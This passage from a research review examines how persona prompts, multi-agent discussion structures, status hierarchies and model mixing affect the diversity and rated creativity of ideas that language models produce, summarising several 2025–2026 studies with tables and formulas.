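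| | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 89 | 63 | 68 |
| Chain-of-thought only | 162 | 135 | 144 |
| Founders | 164 | 196 | 172 |
| Ordinary personas | 208 | 215 | 198 |
| Ordinary personas and chain-of-thought | 264 | 274 | 263 |

Without a persona, GPT-5.6 Sol's first ideas varied very little between sessions. The first ideas of ten sessions covered 4.2 categories on average, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. The lowest possible score is three, when all ten ideas have the same goal, need and form. Deng and colleagues infer that this lack of variety is getting worse as models advance. Their inference rests on one model, though, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 9.1, slightly better than GPT-4o. They also ran GPT-5.6 Sol at low reasoning effort, and more reasoning might have changed its first ideas.

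Ordinary personas lost much of their advantage over founders on the two newer models. Their lead in unique combinations was 44 on GPT-4o, 26 on GPT-5.6 Sol and 19 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. On both newer models, the two kinds of persona produced about equally diverse first ideas, and founders' ideas were slightly farther apart on average. On these models, founders increased fixation about as much as ordinary personas did.

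A possible explanation is that newer models follow persona instructions more closely. A prompt naming the founder of a rowing-machine company may now produce ideas about rowing, where GPT-4o would have offered general fitness technology. This explanation would fit the idea that a persona acts as a sampling cue, but it weakens the case for preferring ordinary people. Using many different personas still has a large advantage over using none.

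Evidence from other tasks supports this. Azad and Baten (2026), in *Ex Ante Evaluation of AI-Induced Idea Diversity Collapse*, tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on short stories, smartphone slogans and alternative uses for objects. They divided the diversity of each model's output by that of people's output, so a score of 1 means equal diversity. All nine combinations of model and task scored below 1. The researchers then gave the models 32 personality profiles, one for each combination of high and low levels of five traits. Diversity rose in every case except GPT-5.4 on alternative uses. GPT-5.4's slogans improved most, from 0.18 to 0.93. The profiles contain no knowledge of smartphones, so added expertise is unlikely to explain that gain.

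### Personas from business students to Martians

If a persona works by steering the model toward unusual ideas, a stranger persona might work better. Terwiesch and colleagues tested this with ideas for products that college students could buy for under $50. They compared the model's ideas with 200 that students in a product design course had written in 2021, before chatbots were common.

The standard prompt gave GPT-4o the persona of "a creative entrepreneur". In the persona condition, it received a different student persona in each of twenty sessions, such as a nursing student who works night shifts. The experiment therefore compared one shared persona with twenty varied ones. Diversity, measured by average embedding distance, rose from 0.679 with the shared persona to 0.757 with the varied ones, close to the 0.773 of the students' own ideas.

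Two other conditions help explain the gain. When each idea came from a separate session with the standard prompt, diversity fell to 0.452, which is the narrow starting point that Deng and colleagues describe. When the prompt began with a random Shakespeare sonnet, diversity rose only to 0.686, so the added text apparently has to be relevant to the task to change the ideas much.

Chain-of-thought prompting did less well than personas here, with a diversity score of 0.698. When Terwiesch and colleagues only asked a model to make each idea bolder, twice, diversity dropped to 0.575, and many of the products became scented. The chain-of-thought prompts also asked for bolder ideas, but they had the model compare the ideas in a list and make them different from one another. That comparison may explain the higher score.

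The researchers assembled five sets of personas for the test of strangeness. The last column shows how much less diverse the resulting ideas were than all 200 student ideas.

| Set | Examples | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Near-identical business students | A first-year accounting major | 0.088 |
| Wealthy professionals | A venture capitalist | 0.048 |
| Varied students | A composition major in a jazz band, a veteran in a wheelchair | 0.029 |
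| Unusual people | A falconer, a yo-yo champion | 0.037 |
| Outlandish characters | A Mars colonist, a sentient cloud | 0.055 |

The varied students did best, although their lead over the outlandish characters, such as the falconer, was not statistically significant. The outlandish characters led the model to ideas that differed from the students' but resembled one another. A Mars colonist is very different from an accounting major but perhaps not so different from a time traveller, who was also in the set. As with the founders, how much the personas differ from one another seems to matter more than how remarkable each one is. Even odd personas add nothing if they all lead to nearly the same output, a problem known as persona collapse.

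Varied personas do not always make ideas more diverse. Terwiesch and colleagues also reanalysed GPT-4's ideas from an earlier study of sustainable business. Adding random personas made the ideas more alike in all four comparisons, in one case raising the average similarity from 0.465 to 0.560. Each set had only about thirty ideas, and the reason for the reversal is unclear.

### Whether the more varied ideas are better

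Neither product study measured the quality of its ideas. Deng and colleagues do not examine how their two mechanisms relate to novelty, feasibility and usefulness, which they leave for later work. In their count, a product that nobody would buy adds as much as a good one if its combination is new. Azad and Baten warn that increasing diversity can reduce quality.

Terwiesch and colleagues collected human ratings for ideas from students and from GPT-4 prompted without the varied personas, but not for ideas from personas such as the nursing student, the falconer and the Mars colonist. College-age raters gave GPT-4's ideas an average purchase intent of 46% to 49%, depending on the prompt, compared with 40% for the students' ideas. GPT-4 wrote 35 of the 40 best-rated ideas. Raters found its ideas slightly less novel, at 36% to 37%, compared with 41% for the students' ideas.

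They also found that the further a student's idea was from the nearest GPT-4 idea, the less people wanted to buy it, but they did not find it significantly more or less novel. This is a reason for caution about seeking ideas that a model rarely produces, since some may be rare because they are poor. That would be one form of the trade-off between novelty and usefulness. These were students' ideas, so the same may not be true of ideas that a model produces with a persona.

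The study closest to a direct test is *Breaking Homogeneity* (Moon, Cho and colleagues, 2026), which gave the Alternative Uses Test to Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model. It compared randomly chosen personas with personas developed to differ widely from one another. To develop these, a model repeatedly rewrote the personas least like the others in a pool, and a program kept the rewrites that clearly differed from the rest. The researchers then selected a small set in which even the two most similar personas were as different as possible.

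| | Spread of ideas | Creativity (model judge) | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 1.42 | 2.72 | 4.30 |
| Random personas | 1.54 | 2.96 | 4.28 |
| Bred personas | 2.53 | 3.10 | 4.08 |

Random personas barely increased the variety of ideas but accounted for nearly two-thirds of the total gain in creativity. Breeding the personas increased variety much more but improved creativity only a little further, while utility fell by about 5%. Another model, rather than people, scored the ideas for creativity.

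Moon and colleagues also tried a prompt written to elicit creative uses, without personas, which produced about twice as much spread as the bred personas did. Adding those personas to this prompt increased the spread by a further 19% and the creativity score by 6%. But the combination scored 3.38 for utility, well below the plain prompt's 4.30. It would suit the volunteer with the broken umbrellas poorly, because the volunteer needs a few things that ten children can make.

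## Teams of agents compared with human teams, with and without personas

In the product-idea experiments, people never rated the ideas that varied personas produced, so the results couldn't show whether personas make ideas better. Hu and colleagues had people rate ideas from teams of GPT-4.1 agents with and without personas. They also tested human teams, single agents and several ways of running a discussion, so the effect of personas can be compared with the effects of these other choices.

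### Six problems and five raters

Two of the six problems were social (plastic waste and unequal education) and two were about business (fragile supply chains and employees who quit). The other two were invented, so a model's training data is unlikely to contain a ready-made solution to them. One was a pandemic that spreads when people say "sorry", and the other was a discovery that singing in the shower for twenty minutes is good for health. Every team had to submit one idea that was both novel and useful.

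The 462 human participants, just over half of them students, worked in 114 teams of three or six. They discussed each problem aloud for up to twelve minutes and produced 341 valid ideas. Agent teams of the same sizes produced 4,541, and single agents produced 179.

GPT-4.1 then rewrote every idea in plain language, in under 100 words, without jargon or invented brand names. This removes much of the advantage that long, grand answers had with the human raters of LLM Discussion. Some of that advantage may remain, because GPT-4.1 was told to shorten long ideas but keep brief ones about the same length. If people submitted shorter ideas than the agents did, the raters still saw less detail in the human ideas.

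Five trained raters scored the ideas for novelty and usefulness without knowing the ideas' source. Their scores agreed well, with an average reliability of 0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness, where 1 is perfect. Hu and colleagues rescaled the scores from 0 to 1 within each problem, then multiplied novelty by usefulness to get creativity. Multiplying gives balanced ideas higher scores, so an idea with 0.5 on both scales gets 0.25, while one with 0.9 and 0.1 gets 0.09.

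### How far the agents were ahead

Agent teams averaged 0.297 for creativity and human teams 0.151. This is a very large difference of 1.5 standard deviations (Cohen's $d = 1.50$). If both sets of scores followed a bell curve, the average agent idea would score higher than about 93% of the human ideas. Nearly all of the lead came from novelty, where agent teams averaged 0.532 and human teams 0.309. Their usefulness scores were about equal, at 0.583 and 0.569.

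The top-scoring idea, at 0.77, turned foreign vocabulary into songs for the shower, with a waterproof speaker that checks the singer's pronunciation. The best human idea scored 0.48, below the 0.50 for an edible mint strip that detects the start of the word "sorry" and closes to block the breath. Nobody had to build the strip, so "useful" here means roughly that a short description sounds workable.

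Agents wrote all 60 of the ideas that ranked in the top ten for creativity on each problem, but they also wrote about 93% of all the ideas, so they would have taken 56 of the 60 places by chance. People took 12 of the 60 places when ideas were ranked on novelty alone and 15 when they were ranked on usefulness alone, three or four times as many as expected by chance. Human teams could evidently produce very novel ideas and very useful ones, but they rarely produced ideas that were both.

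Most of the agents' lead came from the model rather than teamwork. A single GPT-4.1 agent scored 0.253, far above the human teams, and the best GPT-4.1 team set-up raised this to 0.298. Hu and colleagues also tested o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before answering. At high reasoning effort, a single o3 agent scored 0.306 and the best team set-up 0.345. The estimated gains from teamwork, 0.52 and 0.39 standard deviations, are probably somewhat too high. The researchers picked the best of many team set-ups after seeing the scores, and compared it with only thirty single-agent ideas per model.

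Agents compare less well with people on some other kinds of creative work. *Personas in Groups* had agents replay seven Dungeons & Dragons games that people had played, keeping the same characters, opening scenes and turn order. Measured from the text, the agents were less creative but more cohesive than the people, and simple persona prompts did not make their play match human play. Seven games is a small sample, but the difference in the task seems important. A game rewards surprising the other players over hundreds of turns, whereas Hu and colleagues asked for one finished proposal.

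Scientific research is another harder case. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents run by 35 laboratories wrote and reviewed studies for twelve weeks. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. Times Higher Education reported that the agents' work was rigorous but less novel than human research (*Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, 2026). A scientific idea has to differ from published research. Hu and colleagues' raters instead judged novelty relative to the other solutions in the study, most of which came from agents, so an idea could score well without being new to its field.

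The results also do not apply to people who work with a model. In *Q&A*, an interview published by Penn State University, McAuliffe (2026) reports a comparison of 68 human pairs with 72 people who each worked with AI on brainstorming and writing. The people with AI produced more, but the human pairs tended to be more creative.

### What the personas changed

GPT-4.1 was the only model that Hu and colleagues ran both with and without personas. In teams without personas, the prompt gave each agent only a number, as in "You are Agent 1". In same-persona teams, every agent received the same description of a creative person, drawn from a human participant. In different-persona teams, each agent received a description of a different participant, and the descriptions emphasized different styles of creative thinking. The teams were matched on size and discussion rules.

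| GPT-4.1 teams | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.541 | 0.534 | 0.269 |
| Different personas | 0.480 | 0.585 | 0.267 |
| Same persona | 0.461 | 0.587 | 0.258 |

Giving the agents different personas made no significant difference to creativity, but it lowered the novelty of their ideas by 11% and raised their usefulness by 10%. These changes nearly cancel in the product of mean novelty and mean usefulness, which is $0.541 \times 0.534 = 0.289$ without personas and $0.480 \times 0.585 = 0.281$ with them.

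Neither product matches the creativity score in the table, because the researchers multiplied the scores of each idea first and averaged afterwards. For novelty $N$ and usefulness $U$,

$$\text{mean}(N \times U) = \text{mean}(N) \times \text{mean}(U) + \text{cov}(N, U)$$

The covariance between novelty and usefulness is negative when more novel ideas tend to be less useful. Calculated from the published means, it is about −0.020 for teams without personas and −0.014 for teams with different personas. Novelty and usefulness therefore conflicted slightly less in the persona teams, and this difference accounted for most of the remaining gap.

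Each group contained about 480 ideas, so the margin of error on the difference in creativity is roughly ±0.011. A large average benefit from these personas is therefore unlikely. Giving the agents any persona mattered more than giving each agent a different one, since teams whose agents shared one persona showed almost the same shift.

Hu and colleagues suggest that a persona limits an agent to realistic solutions that suit the character. By contrast, Lu and colleagues found that personas raised originality in discussions between GPT-3.5 agents. The two studies used different judges (people in one, GPT-3.5 in the other) and different kinds of persona. A prompt to be a Futurist encourages far-fetched ideas, while a description of an actual person may not.

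The average effect can also be near zero because some personas help and others hurt. When Lu and colleagues tried personas on a single agent, the Futurist gained much more than the Environmentalist. Hu and colleagues chose personas for thinking style rather than knowledge of the problem, so the supply-chain problem had no logistics-manager persona. They also gave every o3 team different personas, so the effect of personas on a reasoning model is unknown. *AI teams significantly outperform human teams at creative problem-solving*, an account by C2D3, the Cambridge data-science centre that helped fund the work, lists agent personas as the team's next subject.

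The result doesn't contradict the gains in diversity from ordinary personas in the fitness-product experiment, because creativity scores measure each idea separately. A user could run twenty persona teams and get a more varied set of ideas that are, on average, no better. Some users would welcome the shift in the table, such as the volunteer with the broken umbrellas, who needs ideas that work on Saturday more than she needs new ones.

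### Five ways to run a discussion

The rules of the discussion affected GPT-4.1's creativity much more than the personas did. The table shows creativity scores for teams of three agents, each with a different persona.

| Structure | What the agents do | GPT-4.1 | o3, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Write ideas, rate them all and submit the top-rated one | 0.212 | 0.322 |
| Open | Talk freely until one agent writes up a final idea | 0.224 | 0.329 |
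| Instructed | Take turns to accept, substantially change or replace the current idea | 0.277 | 0.345 |
| Progressive | Write five radical ideas each, keep the most novel and make them more useful | 0.296 | 0.324 |
| Iterative | Propose a new idea each turn, rate it against the current and recent ones, and continue from the winner | 0.308 | 0.343 |

GPT-4.1's scores span 0.096, about nine times the largest gap between the persona conditions. (The average for iterative refinement is higher than the 0.298 given earlier for GPT-4.1's best team set-up, so the two analyses presumably used different sets of ideas.)

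GPT-4.1 was weak on novelty. Its teams with no discussion scored 0.313 for novelty and 0.674 for usefulness, so the agents seem to have written safe ideas, voted for safe ideas, or both. They also scored lower on creativity than a single agent, which scored 0.253, so having a model choose among several of its own ideas does not always help. In iterative refinement, where every proposal had to try to be more creative than the existing ideas, novelty nearly doubled to 0.613, while usefulness fell to 0.528.

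Ideas changed a great deal in two of the GPT-4.1 teams' instructed discussions about plastic waste. One team began with a scheme that pays people digital credits for their waste, then turned it into blockchain tokens, then DNA tags inside every plastic item, and later floating gardens whose plants and microbes consume plastic. The result scored 0.551. Another team started with neighbourhood recycling hubs and turned them into a hackathon, a game show and a world championship, which scored 0.090. (A table in the paper has the two headings the other way round, but the text and a figure match the order given here.) Each agent that changed an idea had to make major improvements rather than minor edits, so a user who liked the recycling hubs would have seen them replaced by a hackathon by the fourth turn.

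Hu and colleagues measured this wandering with embeddings of each turn. Both human and agent teams had more creative ideas when their conversations strayed further from a central theme. For agents, though, the standardized coefficient for this link shrinks from −0.40 to −0.12 once the analysis accounts for the model and the discussion structure. Much of the link therefore arises because some models and structures produce both wider-ranging conversations and more creative ideas.

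The discussion rules hardly affected o3's creativity. Its scores differed across the rules by at most 0.038 at low reasoning effort and 0.023 at high effort. Hu and colleagues propose that discussion adds little because a reasoning model already deliberates internally, much as a group would. They did not check this by examining o3's reasoning, and the difference between the two ranges is small given standard errors of around 0.01 on each score.

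The separate scores for novelty and usefulness also complicate the explanation that internal deliberation made the discussion redundant, since o3's ideas should then have stayed much the same. At high effort, o3's novelty ranged from 0.465 in open discussion to 0.673 in the progressive structure, while usefulness fell from 0.711 to 0.491. The rules changed o3's ideas a great deal, but the changes cancelled out when novelty and usefulness were multiplied, as they did with GPT-4.1's personas.

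Some teams combined o3 with DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, so their agents differed in model as well as prompt. These teams scored between 0.283 and 0.313, below the all-o3 teams under every structure. Mixing models did not produce better ideas, possibly because the other two models were weaker at these tasks.

Hu and colleagues also tested whether some discussion structures scored higher only because they used more text. They added total token count to a statistical model that already included the structure, the language model and the problem. Token count had almost no effect, and the differences between structures remained. Doubling the turn limit from 30 to 60 made no significant difference either.

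This control makes it unlikely that iterative refinement beat open discussion merely by using more text. But it covers only teams that held a discussion, so it can't show how a single agent would do with the same budget.

The turn-taking rule had a small effect on creativity. Letting the agent that rated its own desire to speak most highly go next lowered creativity by about 0.015 compared with a random order. Hu and colleagues suspect that this rule favours confident agents and reduces exploration.

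### Separate agents or one model in every role

If the procedure matters more than the characters, one model may be able to follow it alone. In *Structured Creativity Methods for Multi-Agent LLMs*, one model simulating a whole Brainwriting group achieved about 70% of the gain in originality that four separate agents did. Brainwriting participants write alone before sharing ideas, which, according to *The Wisdom of Agent Crowds* (2025), reduces the bandwagon effect of ordinary brainstorming. The researchers tested two other workshop methods in the same way. The Disney Method divides the work among a dreamer, a realist and a critic. Double Diamond explores a problem widely before defining it, then does the same with solutions.

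Neither of these two methods significantly improved originality, whether four agents or one model played the roles. The Disney Method's failure is more informative about role-play because that method relies most on giving participants different attitudes.

All 600 ratings came from five model judges, so the results show how language models rate originality. Three models wrote ideas for five tasks under eight conditions, including two baselines, which works out to about fifteen outputs per condition. With a sample that small, the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from the Disney Method.

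*Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) argues that one model can, in principle, exactly reproduce a team of its own copies. If a program gives the model the next agent's instructions at each step, along with exactly the text that agent would have seen and the same sampling settings, then the probabilities for the next word are the same, and so are the probabilities for the whole transcript. The single model often needs less computation because it can reuse its processing of the shared text. By this argument, the remaining 30% of the gain from Brainwriting must come from differences in the instructions or in what the model could see as it wrote, or from chance, and not from the number of agents as such.

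Cui, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Agent Generation Surpasses Multi-Agent Systems in Semantic Diversity*, tested how the text visible to a model affects its answers. They used 300 open-ended questions, such as what would happen if humans could read minds. For each question, a model first listed several perspectives, such as ethical implications or political power. The researchers used perspectives instead of personas because a persona also changes tone and background knowledge in ways that are hard to control.

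They then collected one answer per perspective in three ways. In the first, separate agents took one perspective each and could not see one another's answers until the next round. In the second, a model took the perspectives one at a time and saw its earlier answers. In the third, a model answered from all the perspectives in a single reply. All three ran for four rounds with the same perspectives and the same number of answers.

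Cui and colleagues measured diversity with the Vendi Score,

$$\text{VS} = \exp\Bigl(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i\Bigr)$$

where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of a table of similarities between the answers, scaled to sum to 1. Eight identical answers score 1, and eight completely unrelated answers score 8.

The single reply gave the most diverse answers and the separate agents the least diverse on Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-4.1 mini and Qwen3-32B. With eight perspectives, the separate agents also cost about 4.5 times as much. Agents working in isolation often gave overlapping answers despite their different perspectives, because they couldn't see each other's answers. Their answers typically became much more diverse after the first round, when they could see the earlier ones. To explain the single reply's success, Cui and colleagues also suggest, more tentatively, that a model writing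 a list may have learned to vary the items because people rarely repeat themselves within a list.

The same effect probably explains part of the variety GPT-4o gained in the fitness-product experiment when it wrote ten ideas in one reply.

More varied answers are not necessarily better, and Cui and colleagues did not score theirs for creativity. They did test whether the single reply led to more logical errors, using GPT-4o to check about 210,000 answers for obvious ones. It flagged only 74, and four-fifths of those came from the separate agents.

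In Hu and colleagues' teams with no discussion, agents that saw the ideas already proposed and were told to produce different ones scored 0.033 higher for creativity than agents that wrote alone. *LLM Review* (2026), however, reports that agents writing science fiction did better when blind peer review limited the flow of information between them, and that small models in this arrangement outperformed larger models working alone. Seeing other people's work can help a writer avoid repeating it or tempt the writer to imitate it. For agents, the outcome may depend on whether the prompt asks for something different, as Hu and colleagues' prompt did.

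## Senior and junior personas in simulated research teams

An agent may also treat its teammates' ideas differently depending on whose they are. Developers of simulated research teams often copy the ranks of a university department, with a professor leading a few students. In *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Chen, Tong and colleagues tested how such ranks affect the variety of a team's ideas. Their agents wrote more than 10,000 research proposals on 20 topics in machine learning, such as causal reasoning, robotics and fairness. Most of the agents ran on DeepSeek-V3, an open Chinese model from late 2024.

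### Five kinds of team

A session usually has three agents, which can search the research literature. They discuss the topic for four rounds. In the fifth, one of them turns the discussion into a proposal with a title, a problem, a hypothesis, a method and a plan of experiments. Chen and colleagues ran 50 separate sessions per topic in each setting, producing 1,000 proposals.

A naive team has no ranks or specialities. In a leader-led team, an experienced leader assigns part of the topic to each of two collaborators and later writes the proposal. A horizontal team has three first-year PhD students, and its prompt emphasizes their limited knowledge. A vertical team has a senior expert, a mid-career researcher and a first-year student. An interdisciplinary team always has an AI researcher, a biologist and a medical researcher, even when the topic is kernel learning or software libraries.

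### Counting effectively different proposals

The main measure was the Vendi Score, which Cui and colleagues also used for their single replies and separate agents. Friedman and Dieng adapted it from ecology in *The Vendi Score* (2022). In ecology, a forest with ten species counts as less diverse if nearly all its trees belong to one species. The formula is again $\exp(-\sum_i \lambda_i \log \lambda_i)$, where the $\lambda_i$ are the eigenvalues of the scaled table of similarities.

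For two proposals with similarity $s$, the eigenvalues are $(1+s)/2$ and $(1-s)/2$. If the proposals are identical, $s = 1$ and the eigenvalues are 1 and 0. Since $0 \log 0$ counts as 0, the score is $\exp(0) = 1$. If they are completely dissimilar, $s = 0$, both eigenvalues are $1/2$, and the score is $\exp(\log 2) = 2$.

Real proposals fall in between. Two with a similarity of 0.7 score about 1.5, even if a reader would call them different ideas. Fifty proposals with a similarity of 0.8 between every pair would score only about 3.5, so a score of 3 for fifty proposals doesn't mean they contain three ideas. Comparisons between scores are more informative than the scores themselves. Five PhD students in AI judged by eye which sets of proposals were more diverse, and the Vendi Score agreed with their majority verdict in 87% of cases.

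### Varied students and polished experts

The pooled Vendi Score in the table covers proposals on all topics, and the within-topic score is an average over the 20 topics. Friedman and Dieng advise using the Vendi Score alongside a measure of quality. Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rate 60 proposals from each kind of team on a scale of 1 to 10.

| Team | Vendi, pooled | Vendi, within topic | Overall quality | Novelty | Workability |
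|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizontal | 8.08 | 2.76 | 7.88 | 6.48 | 7.95 |
| Leader-led | 6.93 | 2.29 | 8.03 | 7.08 | 6.43 |
| Vertical | 6.08 | 2.53 | 8.32 | 7.92 | 6.43 |
| Naive | 5.57 | 1.66 or 3.09 | 7.95 | 6.75 | 7.03 |
| Interdisciplinary | 4.65 | 2.20 | 8.50 | 8.02 | 6.42 |

(Two analyses in the paper imply different within-topic scores for the naive teams. One may have used agents without a persona and the other three identical senior researchers, since the paper describes naive teams in both ways.)

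The student teams produced the most diverse set of proposals and the interdisciplinary experts the least diverse, but the experts' proposals scored 0.62 points higher on quality. Chen and colleagues consider this a modest loss of quality for the extra diversity. But the judge, which was the same model that wrote the proposals, gave most of them a mark close to 8, and the quality gap is large relative to that narrow spread (Cohen's $d = 1.46$).

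The ranking by novelty is almost the reverse of the ranking by diversity. The judge rated the students' individual proposals the least novel and the easiest to carry out, perhaps because their prompt told them not to write beyond a beginner's level. The better choice of team therefore depends on whether the user wants one bold proposal or twenty different ones.

The interdisciplinary teams scored low in large part because their membership was fixed. The final prompt required the AI researcher to combine principles from biology and medicine, whatever the topic. "Clinical", "biological" and "multi-scale" are among the ten most common words in these teams' titles. Proposals on robotics and on kernel learning will look alike if both have to be biomedical. The students' lead over the experts is 74% in the pooled scores but only 25% within a topic, where this effect matters less. The students still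 led with a newer model, GPT-5.1, scoring 2.87 within a topic against 1.66 for the interdisciplinary experts.

### Deference to a leader

Chen and colleagues blame the low diversity partly on deference. In one session on reinforcement learning, the leader asked one collaborator to discuss exploration and the other to discuss scaling. Neither suggested another direction, and the proposal combined the leader's two themes. In a student team's discussion of causal reasoning, by contrast, one agent admitted confusion about how researchers check causal assumptions in real data, which opened a new line of inquiry.

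The collaborators' turns were also more similar to the leader's opening statement (0.63 on average) than the students' turns were to their first speaker's (0.44). Agreeable openings such as "Building on" appeared in about 61% of leader-led sessions, while signs of open disagreement appeared in fewer than 1%.

Some of this deference comes from the collaborators' prompt, which told them to follow the leader's assignments and build on others' ideas. The two collaborators also wrote less, about 340 words per session between them compared with about 1,200 for the students, but they added about as much new content per turn.

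A junior persona evidently does not increase variety by itself. When Chen and colleagues put three senior or three junior researchers in a leaderless discussion among equals, the seniors' proposals were slightly more diverse, with an average within-topic score of 3.02 compared with 2.89. Whether the prompt gave firm instructions or invited free exploration made no significant difference. In another of their experiments, in which every agent saw the full conversation, the gap was larger, with senior researchers scoring 3.13 and students 2.24.

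Chen and colleagues conclude that expertise reduces diversity only when combined with hierarchy. This fits the within-topic scores of the leader-led teams, though those teams had the second-highest pooled score. It does not fit the interdisciplinary teams well, because their three experts had no leader. The required mix of fields seems to explain those teams' results better.

More controlled experiments confirm that a label alone can make an agent yield. Barkett (2026), in *Status Hierarchies in Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4.1-nano rate the sentiment of film reviews. Each then saw the other's status and rating and could revise its own rating. The copy labelled a junior trainee moved towards its partner's rating in 59% of trials, compared with 24% for the copy labelled a senior expert and team leader. When one of the two was the weaker GPT-3.5, differences in ability mattered more.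 When GPT-3.5 had the senior label, both models yielded about 75% of the time.

Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Belief in Authority*, studied longer conversations about which of two texts was better. One agent was labelled "General Public" and the other was given a label such as Judge, Mentor or Expert, with all other instructions the same. Over twelve turns, the General Public agent usually moved towards the other agent's initial choice. With DeepSeek R1 and an Expert, for example, agreement on one set of texts rose from 82.5% to 95%. The authority figures seemed to prevail by holding their position while the other agent was flexible. With GPT-4o, an authority that stayed neutral did not have this effect.

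Other results suggest that agents will go along with almost anyone. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) tested eight models and found conformity of 80% to 88% at every level of authority. The models were about as likely to follow a norm that a few people had mentioned casually as an order from executives. *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (2026) cites experiments by Anthropic in which a prompt establishing a hierarchy among agents changed little.

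The results may conflict because comparisons of hierarchies tend to change the prompts, roles and tools at the same time, as *Loop-Back Authority in LLM Agent Teams* (2026) points out. The comparison of the five research teams has the same problem. A cleaner test would add a leader to the student teams and leave every other instruction unchanged.

### Shared assumptions

The other part of Chen and colleagues' explanation is that all the agents run on one model. A "sceptic" and an "expert" therefore share the same training and the same idea of a safe proposal, so their agreement is weak evidence that a proposal is sound. To test this, the researchers built teams from three models: DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.

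On five topics, mixing models raised within-topic diversity by 34% for interdisciplinary teams compared with the single-model baseline. Diversity rose by 15% for leader-led teams, which was not statistically significant, and hardly changed for student teams. Chen and colleagues take the uneven gains as evidence that hierarchy causes the narrowing and that using different models can counteract it. But when they ran the mixed student teams on all 20 topics, diversity rose by 24%, from 2.76 to 3.40. Mixing models therefore seems to increase diversity more generally. It may not make the ideas better, since the mixed teams that Hu and colleagues tested scored below all-o3 teams.

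### More agents and denser communication

Chen and colleagues also varied the size of the team from three agents to seven. (The teams that Hu and colleagues compared with people had three or six.) The Vendi Score per agent fell from 1.03 to 0.47, which they describe as a steep loss of efficiency. The total score actually rose slightly:

$$\frac{3.09}{3} = 1.03 \qquad\qquad \frac{3.32}{7} \approx 0.47$$

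The per-agent score falls only because it is divided by seven agents instead of three. Dividing by team size is also hard to interpret, because the score describes 50 proposals from separate sessions. Each session yields one proposal however many agents take part, so there is no particular reason to expect the score to grow in proportion to the team. Still, a 7% gain in diversity is small for more than twice as many agents. Running more sessions with small teams would at least produce more proposals.

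To vary how agents communicated, the researchers tested the nominal group technique, a method from human groups in which participants write down their ideas before seeing anyone else's. They also tried random subgroups, which the program reshuffles each round and whose members cannot see the other subgroups' discussions. Early contributions were most diverse when agents began by writing down ideas independently. Subgroups sustained the most criticism in the second half of the discussion. Chen and colleagues conclude that dense communication makes agents agree too soon.

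In tests of the final proposals, however, some teams produced more diverse work when they discussed openly from the start. When three senior researchers on DeepSeek-V3 saw the whole conversation throughout, their proposals scored 3.13 for diversity within a topic, compared with 2.67 when they began with blind writing. Their proposals were more diverse with open discussion on all 20 topics. Interdisciplinary teams on GPT-5.1 also scored higher with open discussion, at 2.82 compared with 2.53. For student teams, the difference was negligible.

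Perhaps having agents write without seeing each other's work makes every session begin with the model's most typical ideas, which later rounds then refine. Cui and colleagues' isolated agents gave overlapping answers, which fits this explanation. Working independently may help copies of one model less than it helps people, who start from different knowledge.

### Variety within a session and across sessions

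Chen and colleagues followed discussions from round to round and found that the ideas spread further apart even as the group settled on a general direction. The Vendi Scores above instead measure how much the final proposals of separate sessions differ from one another, so they can be low even when each discussion ranges widely.

The volunteer with the broken umbrellas, who would see only one session, might get all the variety she needs from a lively discussion. A funding body that received fifty proposals from fifty such teams would notice the repetition among them. GPT-4o's fitness ideas showed the same pattern, with variety within each list but repetition across lists.

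Prompts that encourage criticism may broaden one discussion without changing the conclusions that discussions usually reach. To make separate sessions differ, a developer can vary their starting points, for example by giving each session different personas. This works only if the model behaves differently under different personas.

### Persona collapse

Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, tested personas that never talked to one another. They wrote 1,144 personas, each with 26 attributes such as age, country, occupation, politics, hobbies and personality traits. Eight models played each persona, answering a 44-item personality questionnaire, judging 131 moral dilemmas and writing self-introductions. The researchers also had questionnaire answers from 2,058 people in the United States.

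They treated each set of 44 answers as a point in a space with 44 dimensions and compared the cloud of personas with the cloud of people, using three measures. For coverage, they drew a sphere around each person, reaching as far as one of that person's nearest human neighbours, and counted the share of spheres that contained at least one persona. For uniformity, they used the Hopkins statistic,

$$H = \frac{\sum d_{\text{random}}}{\sum d_{\text{random}} + \sum d_{\text{persona}}}$$

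where $d_{\text{random}}$ is the distance from a randomly placed point to the nearest persona and $d_{\text{persona}}$ is the distance from a sampled persona to its nearest neighbour. A value near 0.5 means that the personas are scattered irregularly, and a value near 1 means that they sit in tight clusters. The third measure, complexity, estimates how many independent dimensions the answers vary along in each neighbourhood.

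| Questionnaire answers | Coverage | Uniformity ($H$) | Complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.00 | 0.57 | 14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.80 | 0.71 | 7.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.64 | 0.70 | 5.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.47 | 0.69 | 5.3 |
| CoSER-Llama-8B (role-play) | 0.16 | 0.91 | 4.6 |
| MiniMax-M2-Her (role-play) | 0.06 | 0.50 | 22.3 |

No model matched people on all three measures. Qwen3-4B reached most of the human range but varied along half as many dimensions as people did. CoSER-Llama-8B, trained on characters from literature, chose the neutral answer 84% of the time. MiniMax-M2-Her's answers were varied but mostly unlike those of any human respondent. Adding more personas, up to 1,100, barely helped.

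Collapse also depended on the task. On the moral dilemmas, CoSER-Llama-8B gave the widest range of answers of any model. In the self-introductions, models stated the persona's gender 89% of the time and its country 86% of the time, but its social class only 23% of the time. The count relied on keywords, so it may have missed indirect references to class.

Qwen3-32B followed its personas closely but exaggerated the traits it was told about. Personas with a high level of a trait differed from those with a low level by 13.7 standard deviations on average, while personality researchers would call a difference of 2 huge. The model also lost much of the finer variation between individuals.

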